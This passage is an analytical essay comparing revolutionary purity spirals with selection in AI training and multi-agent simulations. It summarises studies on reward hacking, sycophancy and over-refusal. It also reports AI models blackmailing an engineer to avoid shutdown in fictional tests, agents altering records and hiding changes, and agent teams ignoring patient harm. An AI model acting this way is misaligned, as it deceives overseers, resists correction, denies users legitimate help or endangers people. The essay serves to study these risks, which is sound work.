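People who enforce a norm because they overestimate its support might stop if they learned its true level of support. In the wine experiment, one dissenter was not enough to make this happen. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) tested a more direct remedy in *"Everybody's doing it"*. Members of a group repeatedly chose between two options and earned more if they chose the same one as the others. A norm was bad if most members would have been better off had everyone switched.

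A bad norm could survive even if everyone in the group knows that nobody likes it, so giving people that information may not help. Suppose that you gain 3 by switching away from the norm but lose 1 for each member who doesn't switch. In a group of six, you lose 2 overall if you switch alone and gain 3 if everybody switches. Even if all six know this, each may wait for somebody else to move first.

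In the experiment, however, bad norms lasted mainly in groups whose members did not know one another's preferences, and they were more persistent when the reward for matching others was high. This result fits the simulation of false enforcement and supports Habryka's advice to survey a group's members.

A revolutionary faction would find this remedy hard to use. The experimenters had assigned everyone's preferences, so they knew them without needing anyone to trust a survey. The players also had only two fixed options, so none of them could respond to the news by proposing a third that was stricter than both.

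## How selection in AI training compares with selection in a faction

The players in that experiment had only two fixed options, but a language model can write almost anything, so training has much more room to push it toward an extreme. Whether that happens depends on how developers score its answers and what constrains the model.

### How developers train a model on judgements

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and usually then from examples of good answers. By this stage it assigns some probability to every possible answer to a question. Developers then adjust these probabilities using judgements of the model's own answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

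1. The model writes pairs of answers to many questions, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judge's choices by giving every answer a score. If one answer scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that the judge would prefer it 73 percent of the time.
3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

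The update includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward/*λ*)

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when *λ* is 1, and 55 times as likely when *λ* is 0.25. The penalty matters because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from its errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

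### Reaching an extreme without rivals

Sometimes the highest-scoring way to meet a goal is an extreme one that nobody intended. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls this *edge instantiation*. Its page on the subject gives the example of an AI system told to fill a cauldron. If the score rises with the amount of water, flooding the workplace scores higher than pouring in four buckets. Setting a pass mark may not solve the problem, because a system that needs only four buckets could still keep refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. These are thought experiments about very capable planners, and the page describes the problem as much less severe for weaker systems.

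A milder version is common in current training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model's score often keeps rising after the real quality of its answers has begun to fall.

Edge instantiation meets Haynes's first condition, that there is no upper limit, but it doesn't require competition. A reward model can apply the same scale throughout training and still score each slightly harsher answer slightly higher. So if training made a model extreme, that alone would not be evidence of outbidding.

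Researchers can sometimes check which answers a reward model scores highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how ten reward models scored every possible answer one token long (a token is a word or part of a word). There are far too many longer answers to score them all.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes flattery more common, and the same mathematics applies to harshness. Training amplifies a trait if it is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Under light training, harsh answers become more common if they score better on average. Under heavier training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every mild answer scores 1, while harsh answers score 5 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Harsh answers score worse on average, and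 lighter training (*λ* = 2) makes them rarer. Heavier training (*λ* = 1) makes them more common because it gives the occasional 5 much more weight.

### Comparing the two part by part

| | In a faction | In training on judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Leaders, crowds or fellow members, some of them competitors | People or a reward model, who are not competing |
| What the judge sees | Votes, speeches, denunciations | The text of an answer |
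| The standard | Often rises with what members do | Stays fixed until developers retrain the reward model |
| Whether competitors see each other | Usually | Usually not, since the model writes each answer separately |
| Who or what goes | Members, through expulsion, prison or death | No one, but some answers become rarer |
| Fear and exit | Members may be afraid, and some can leave | Neither plays a part |

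The closest similarity is that both kinds of judge see only outward behavior. Stalin could read Budennyi's note but could not know what Budennyi thought, and a judge in AI training sees only the model's answer. If judges like answers that sound devoted to a cause, training will produce more of them, whatever else it does to the model.

The biggest difference is that a purge replaces people or frightens them, while training alters the dispositions of a single system. Developers select among answers, but the same model then behaves differently, much as a frightened official does. The official may return to his old habits once the danger has passed, as the Soviet police did within days of Stalin's telegram, whereas a trained model keeps its new disposition until someone trains it again.

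Outbidding in the strict sense also requires people to know what their rivals have offered. Lezay-Marnésia's politician had to hear a violent speech before he could outdo it. In ordinary training, a model writes each answer without access to the others, but a judge who always prefers the more extreme of two answers can have a similar effect over many rounds.

### The mathematics of curated retraining

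Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user several pictures, and the ones users pick can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues for many rounds. In each round the model produces *K* candidates, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to *e*^reward. Developers then train the next model on the picks. When *K* is very large, the share of output *x* changes like this:

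next share of *x* = present share of *x* × *e*^(reward of *x*) / average of *e*^reward

This is the earlier formula with *λ* set to 1. After *t* rounds, the result is the same as training the first model once with *λ* set to 1/*t*, so ten modest rounds together weaken the penalty tenfold.

The update rule implies that the average of *e*^reward rises in each round by its variance divided by its current value. The average therefore climbs quickly when the outputs' scores differ a lot, because users have plenty to choose between, and doesn't change when all the outputs score the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the long run the average approaches the highest available score and the variance falls to zero.

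For example, a model might give mild answers 90 percent of the time, firm ones 9 percent and harsh ones 1 percent, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The table shows the rounded results.

| Round | Mild | Firm | Harsh | Average reward | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
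| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.46 | 0.52 |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% | 1.94 | 0.07 |

The variance rises at first as harsh answers become more common, then shrinks as they replace the others. The average reward rises fastest just after round 2, when the variance is greatest.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the process never produces an output that the first model could not. In the limit, it produces only the first model's highest-scoring outputs, in their original proportions. If the first model never gave a "ferocious" answer, the share of such answers stays at zero, because each round only multiplies the existing share. In this respect curated retraining resembles a group of ten that expels its moderates but never becomes more committed than its most committed founder.

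But this is a weak guarantee for language models, which give almost every text a probability slightly above zero. With an enormous number of candidates, ferocious answers that start at one in a million and have a reward of 5 would reach 93 percent by round 4 under the formula. An output's share can grow at most *K*-fold per round, so with four candidates ferocious answers would need at least ten rounds to become the majority. A developer who drew only 10,000 samples would probably never see one. However, the proof assumes that each new model copies the selected outputs exactly. Real models generalise, so training one on harsh answers might make it more likely to write harsher ones that nobody had selected.

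Ferbach and colleagues show that when real data is mixed in at every round, the average still ends up higher than it began, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the curated share is small enough. In the example, harsh answers level off at 41 percent if half of each round's training data comes from the original mixture, and at about 2 percent if nine-tenths does. So real data can keep harsh answers from taking over, but it may need to make up a large share of the training data.

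Ferbach and colleagues tried this with an image generator. When the reward favoured pictures of planes and they used no real data, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the object was. Some kinds of picture still became more common at the expense of others, although the reward wasn't designed to favour any of them. When two-thirds of the data was real, the proportions stayed roughly even.

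### Two models that train on each other's outputs

A faction has many members, but Ferbach and colleagues studied one model in isolation. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) extended the mathematics to two models that each train partly on the other's curated outputs. They proved that both models stabilize if every round includes enough real data. But more curation does not always bring a model closer to what its own users want.

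In their main test, one image generator's users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Half of each round's training data was real and half was curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures per round for the warm-colour model. This raised its score with its own users as long as no more than 30 percent of its generated training data came from the other model. Above that share, the extra pictures lowered its score because many of them reflected the wrong taste. When both models depended strongly on each other, neither produced many pictures that its own users liked.

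The interaction therefore made the models worse at their own goals rather than more extreme. The users had opposing tastes, which never depended on what the other model produced, so neither model had a rising standard to beat. To resemble the Jacobins more closely, the setup would need judges who all liked the same quality and repeatedly compared which model had more of it.

### The argument that training could spiral

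Judges often compare answers with each other instead of marking them against a fixed requirement. If they prefer the firmer of two answers in one round, and the next round's model produces only firm answers, they may then prefer the harsher of those. The mathematics shows that repeated rounds make this worse, and penalising the model for drifting may not help. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) notes that developers sometimes measure drift from the previous round's model instead of the original, so the reference point moves along with the model.

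The judges can also change. Gauthier and colleagues studied the effects of repeatedly retraining the reward model on the language model's latest answers. The language model learns to produce poor answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce its mistakes. In their smaller tests, this reinforcement was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

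People's tastes may drift too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that judges gradually come to like whatever the model shows them most. With no real data, an image generator went from about 10 percent planes to over 95 percent in 20 rounds when its judges initially preferred planes, and its output became mostly cats when they initially preferred cats.

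The judges' standard moves, but this is weak evidence for a purity spiral. Their taste moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's average output in each round, so their initial preference probably explains most of the result. Their taste also never moves beyond what the model already produces, whereas a crowd in a purity spiral always wants more than the last speaker offered. In the theory by Wei and colleagues, any output with a large enough initial advantage can take over, so a mild answer could do so as easily as a harsh one.

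### The argument that it would not

If the reward stays fixed and the penalty still refers to the original model, the formula gives an end point that further training doesn't move. The end point may be bad, but the process doesn't tend to escalate beyond it. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, two runs with 90 percent real data stayed close to even proportions, although one began with judges who wanted planes and the other with judges who wanted cats.

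Retraining the reward model can also make it more accurate. Wolf and colleagues trained a small language model over four rounds, using a much larger, fixed reward model to stand in for human judges. In each round they trained a new, smaller reward model on fresh comparisons. The language model tended to exploit its reward model's errors less in later rounds, especially when the researchers kept all the earlier comparisons, though the problem never quite disappeared. Gauthier and colleagues got much worse results, but they also assumed a fixed set of true preferences behind the judgements, so that assumption alone cannot explain the difference. It may matter more how well the reward model can learn those preferences and whether it has access to older comparisons.

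Judges of AI outputs can mark down excess, and they normally risk nothing by doing so, unlike people who call for leniency during a purge. In the worked example, if users gave firm answers 1 point and both mild and harsh answers 0, after five rounds about 94 percent of the answers would be firm and fewer than one in a thousand would be harsh.

Disagreement among judges also helps. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one of two groups with different tastes is picked at random each time to choose the outputs. If each group gives low scores to the other's favourites, the model ends up producing both kinds, roughly in proportion to how often each group chooses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly find that averaging several reward models reduces the harm from their errors, unless the models all make the same errors. A developer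 whose judges all think alike lacks this protection, as does a club that has expelled everyone who disagreed.

On balance, training can easily push a model to an extreme, but it produces a spiral only if the standard keeps rising. That is most likely when like-minded judges make new comparisons in every round and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

### What the revolutions suggest about learned values

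A model that learns from human writing may pick up ordinary human values, but these may not make it resist extremes. Many revolutionaries had such values and went to extremes anyway. Robespierre, for example, had once opposed the death penalty, and Ke Qingshi privately doubted the purge he carried out in Shanghai.

One explanation is that the setting made them extreme. In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, Habryka estimates that social incentives could push about 90 percent of people into extreme beliefs or violence. He cites Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and the success of military drafts. He thinks most people behave decently because groups that drive their members to extremes tend to destroy themselves, leaving moderate groups to shape everyone else. The 90 percent is a guess, but the timing of the violence gives the idea some support.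 The killings in Beijing, for example, surged within days of the order that kept the police away from the students.

The other explanation is that most people's values held up reasonably well, and the disaster came from Stalin, Mao and a small number of enthusiasts. Many Red Guards opposed the beatings, and Jiang Weiqing resisted the purge of rightists in Jiangsu. Habryka also allows that people with very atypical minds sometimes gain power and set bad incentives.

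Both explanations can be true, because unusual people may create the setting to which ordinary people respond. But they suggest different worries about AI. If the setting matters most, ordinary values are weak protection for a model whose training rewards something else. If a few unusual people matter most, the danger comes mainly from whoever chooses the judges. The rarity of extreme dispositions is also little comfort. A society can restrain the one person in a hundred who is brutal, but in the worked example five rounds of selection raised the frequency of a habit from 1 percent to 94 percent.

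The comparison with people is also loose. Officials under Stalin and Mao feared for their lives and families, and preference training does not depend on such fear. But those officials could keep their private doubts and act on them later, whereas training can change the values that were supposed to make a model resist it.

Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests when those values might hold. The change in a trait is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the starting model shows it. If a model almost never gives harsh answers, a single round of training with a strong penalty will add very few. Over many rounds with a moving anchor, *p* can grow, and each round can then add more harsh answers.

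## Experiments with language models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of a process much like curated retraining. They trained two language models on the messages that a simulated audience preferred, then checked whether the models' messages had become more populist or less honest.

### Training on what an audience likes

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models by current standards, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20, each with a different biography. For each of 1,024 items, El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what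 the audience would say about both messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

A more capable model, GPT-4o, then read the messages for 1,024 new items and flagged several kinds of fault. The ranges in the table cover the two versions of the training.

| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
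| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |

After training, almost every fault became more common, although Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation. Some of the changes in the campaign statements resemble outbidding. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained model said he opposed an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". The second version shows commitment by attacking somebody else, as a denunciation at the Jacobin Club did.

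The effects are mostly small, however. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent in one version of the training, but only from about 9 faulty pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The margins of error that El and Zou report come from grading the same messages three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

The link between winning and misbehaving is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 12.5 percent rise in populist rhetoric, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. In the sales task, Qwen became less honest while gaining almost no customers.

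El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had only demographic profiles, such as age, education and income, in place of biographies. Populism still rose by an average of 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The behaviors that training amplifies therefore depend on the audience. The audience also mattered for Hébert's followers, who discovered that Parisians would not rise for them. At least some of the gains carried over to real people in a test limited to sales, where they preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

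This was a single round of training with an audience whose tastes never changed, so it did not test a moving standard. Training raised the odds that one of Qwen's campaign statements would be populist by a factor of about 1.18. If each further round with the same audience raised the odds by the same factor, roughly 65 percent of the statements would be populist after ten rounds. Even that would not show a purity spiral, because GPT-4o recorded only whether a statement was populist. To detect a rising standard, researchers would have to measure how extreme each statement was and whether voters who had become used to one level of extremity began to prefer more extreme statements.

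### Training on displays of good conduct

Developers also reward answers that look helpful, cautious or ethical, and a judge can mistake the appearance for the quality. For example, users may mistake agreement for help, and under the conditions that Shapira and colleagues worked out, training then makes flattery more common. This training makes the model more inclined to flatter, and it also makes the model's agreeable answers a worse signal of how useful it is.

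Excessive refusal works in a similar way. If a developer penalises harmful answers but not needless refusals, the model can protect its score by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The charge of insufficient vigilance gave Soviet officials much the same incentive. Again the model's disposition changes, and its refusals become a worse signal because they no longer show that it can recognise harm. The developer could supply the missing penalty by adding harmless requests to the training and marking down refusals of them.

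*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether good displays lead to good conduct elsewhere. The researchers work on the Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases so similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations, so most of the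 improvement was limited to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. It took only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth of the number needed to get the same test result with imitation dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. Because the model had never practised the situation in the test, this is reasonable evidence that its disposition changed as well as its signal.

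The quality of the advice greatly affected the misconduct rate. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

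A written constitution is closer to a fixed standard than a choice between two answers, because its requirements do not depend on what another answer offers. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether this difference made the training work better, and they never had models compete to be more ethical. An audit also cannot observe a disposition directly. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. A model that no longer blackmails anyone may still do some of these things.

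### Discussion among AI agents

When people discuss a question, they tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, each a language model playing one member of a group, do the same. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned positive. They discussed one question until they agreed, then each rated it again.

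Over 24 runs with three different language models, the average rating moved by −0.09, which is too small to distinguish from no change. In 21 of the runs, the group ended between 1 and 2, near its starting average of 1.5. Liu and colleagues also told the agents that they would rather say what they really thought than take a middle position. The agents then talked two and a half times as much but did not become more extreme.

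Having to reach agreement encourages compromise, but the people in the study that Liu and colleagues were imitating also had to agree, and they polarized. The result depends on wording, though, and under one description of the agents the average moved by −0.44. The researchers had also given the agents their opinions minutes earlier, whereas a Jacobin had usually held his for years.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, gave agents more detailed characters based on real people's survey answers. They used GPT-4o, by then an old model, to rerun experiments in which 771 groups of people had discussed foreign policy. Some groups decided as equals, and others had a leader who heard advice and then decided alone. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, the agents rarely changed their minds. In one discussion, five agents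 considered whether to save 200 lives for certain or gamble on saving all 600. After seven rounds, four still wanted the safe option and one still wanted the gamble.

In another of these transcripts, a group discussed a trade proposal written by China. The advisers distrusted China and demanded automatic penalties, but the leader ended with a stronger position than any of them, in favour of the deal. This was not outbidding, because the leader had liked the proposal from the start and was the most conciliatory member of the group. It is also only one conversation, which Zhu and colleagues picked as an illustration.

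Agents in a third study converged strongly. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents debate 362 contentious topics from an online forum. One agent played an analyst who relied on evidence, and the other played an ethicist. Their final statements had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, where 1 means identical. Pairs of contrarians agreed less often, but a moderator instructed to build consensus brought many of them to agreement.

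Such a measure can overstate agreement, because two opposing statements about abortion share most of their vocabulary. It also does not distinguish agents that converge on an extreme view from agents that meet in the middle.

However, Zhu and colleagues cite simulations by Jinghua Piao and others in which agents' opinions did polarize as they talked. These agents could choose whom to talk to, and they formed ties with agents who shared their views. The other agents discussed here had no such choice. This difference may matter, because agents who choose like-minded company can hear less disagreement, as the remaining members of a faction do when moderates leave.

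In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a financial crisis with 104 agents to test how a few extremists would affect a larger population. They instructed 1, 5 or 10 of the agents to spread panic and never change their minds. The agents rated questions such as how likely they were to withdraw their savings, on scales from 1 to 7. By the last round, the average rating had moved towards the extremists' position by 2.80 points with one extremist and by 2.83 with either five or ten.

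Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before any discussion, and they never let the agents discuss the crisis without extremists. Their results therefore don't show that a single extremist can radicalise a hundred others. The agents might have become more radical anyway, since they were reading about failing banks and writing a diary entry about the crisis every round. That would explain why ten extremists had no more effect than one.

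The comparison between models also shows that a group's first reaction is a poor guide to where it will settle, whatever caused the movement. In a simulated election with five extremists, agents running on three of the models moved by 2.8 to 2.9 points and stayed there. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 2.5 points in the first round but ended the fifth only 0.9 points from where they began.

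Chen and colleagues did include a comparison without extremists in a repeated game where pairs of agents could cooperate or cheat each other. Without extremists, agents running on GPT-5.5 cooperated 95 percent of the time. When some agents always cheated, the population as a whole cooperated 83 percent of the time. If there were five of these cheaters, as in most of the experiments, their own behavior would account for only about 5 points of the 12-point drop, so the other agents must also have cooperated less. The examples that Chen and colleagues print suggest that the others were protecting themselves. After a few betrayals, ordinary agents began to cheat the cheater and explained that cooperation felt unsafe. This motive is closer to the fear of losing that drove the fighting at Qinghua than to a contest of zeal.

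### Teams in which nobody takes charge

A group of agents can also behave badly because each does too little. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals conflicted, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to prioritize saving lives over limiting costs.

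Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs that caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. Capability does not explain the pattern in general, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

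Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, and the agents were less likely to check what the whole program did to patients. Those that noticed a problem often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Psychologists have described similar behavior in bystanders in emergencies.

This is almost the reverse of a purity spiral, in which everyone watches for faults and tries to be first to denounce them. The agents were not competing, and nobody rewarded them for going further than the others, so the remedies differ. Group chats and mutual criticism gave agents more chances to hold one another to account but did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the program. In a faction, by contrast,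 giving someone special responsibility for finding enemies tends to add to the danger, as Yezhov's career shows.

### An experiment that would test for a purity spiral

None of these experiments both rewards agents for showing more commitment than their peers and removes the least committed agents, though a fairly simple experiment could.

In each imaginary club, ten agents propose a penalty, in days of suspension, for a member who has broken a minor rule. There is no maximum penalty and no agreed answer, so the task meets both of Haynes's conditions. In every round, the agents see one another's proposals and each receives a score. In half of the clubs, any proposal of 15 days or more earns full marks, while in the other half a proposal has to exceed the club's last average. In half of the clubs under each scoring rule, the researchers secretly replace the two most lenient agents after each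 round with copies of other members. The other clubs keep all their members.

| | Everyone stays | The most lenient are secretly replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days is enough | Penalties settle near 15 days | The average may climb towards the harshest members, then stops |
| Must beat the last average | Penalties keep rising | Penalties keep rising, probably faster |

These predictions come from the simple ten-member models described earlier. If penalties levelled off in all four kinds of club, that would cast serious doubt on the outbidding theory, at least for AI agents.

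The replacements have to be secret because telling agents about them would give the agents a reason to avoid being among the most lenient. Removal would then act as a second standard that shifts with the group, even if 15 days still earns full marks. Comparing secret with announced replacements would separate the selection effect from the incentive effect, which He and Wu could not do with the records of Chinese counties.

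The researchers would also need to know how harsh the agents could be at the start. Ten opening proposals are too few to show much of a language model's range. Several thousand would give a better idea of whether later penalties were new or had only become more common.

The researchers could show the agents their scores, which would affect them only during the conversation, or retrain the model on the highest-scoring proposals. In both versions, they should ask each agent after every round what penalty it would choose if nobody were scoring it. They should then give the same model unrelated tasks, such as marking an essay or advising on a parking fine. Harshness that appeared only in front of the club would be a display, but if it also appeared in the unrelated tasks, the training would have changed the model's disposition, as the advice on dilemmas seems to have done for Claude. Private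 answers are imperfect evidence, because a model may treat the private question as another test.

Separate clubs would test the rival explanations. In some, the agents would learn that rule-breaking threatens the club's survival, and in others a leader would announce the penalty he wanted. Neither kind would have scores or replacements, so if penalties rose just as far in these clubs, competition would not be necessary to explain the result. Another set of clubs should discuss the case with no threat, leader or score, a comparison missing from the simulated financial crisis. The researchers would need many clubs of each kind, because ten agents that read one another's proposals count as a single observation.

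Finally, the researchers could announce halfway through the experiment that 15 days was now enough for everyone, much as Stalin called off the mass operations. Agents that were only trying to raise their score should soon return to about 15 days, but a retrained model might not.
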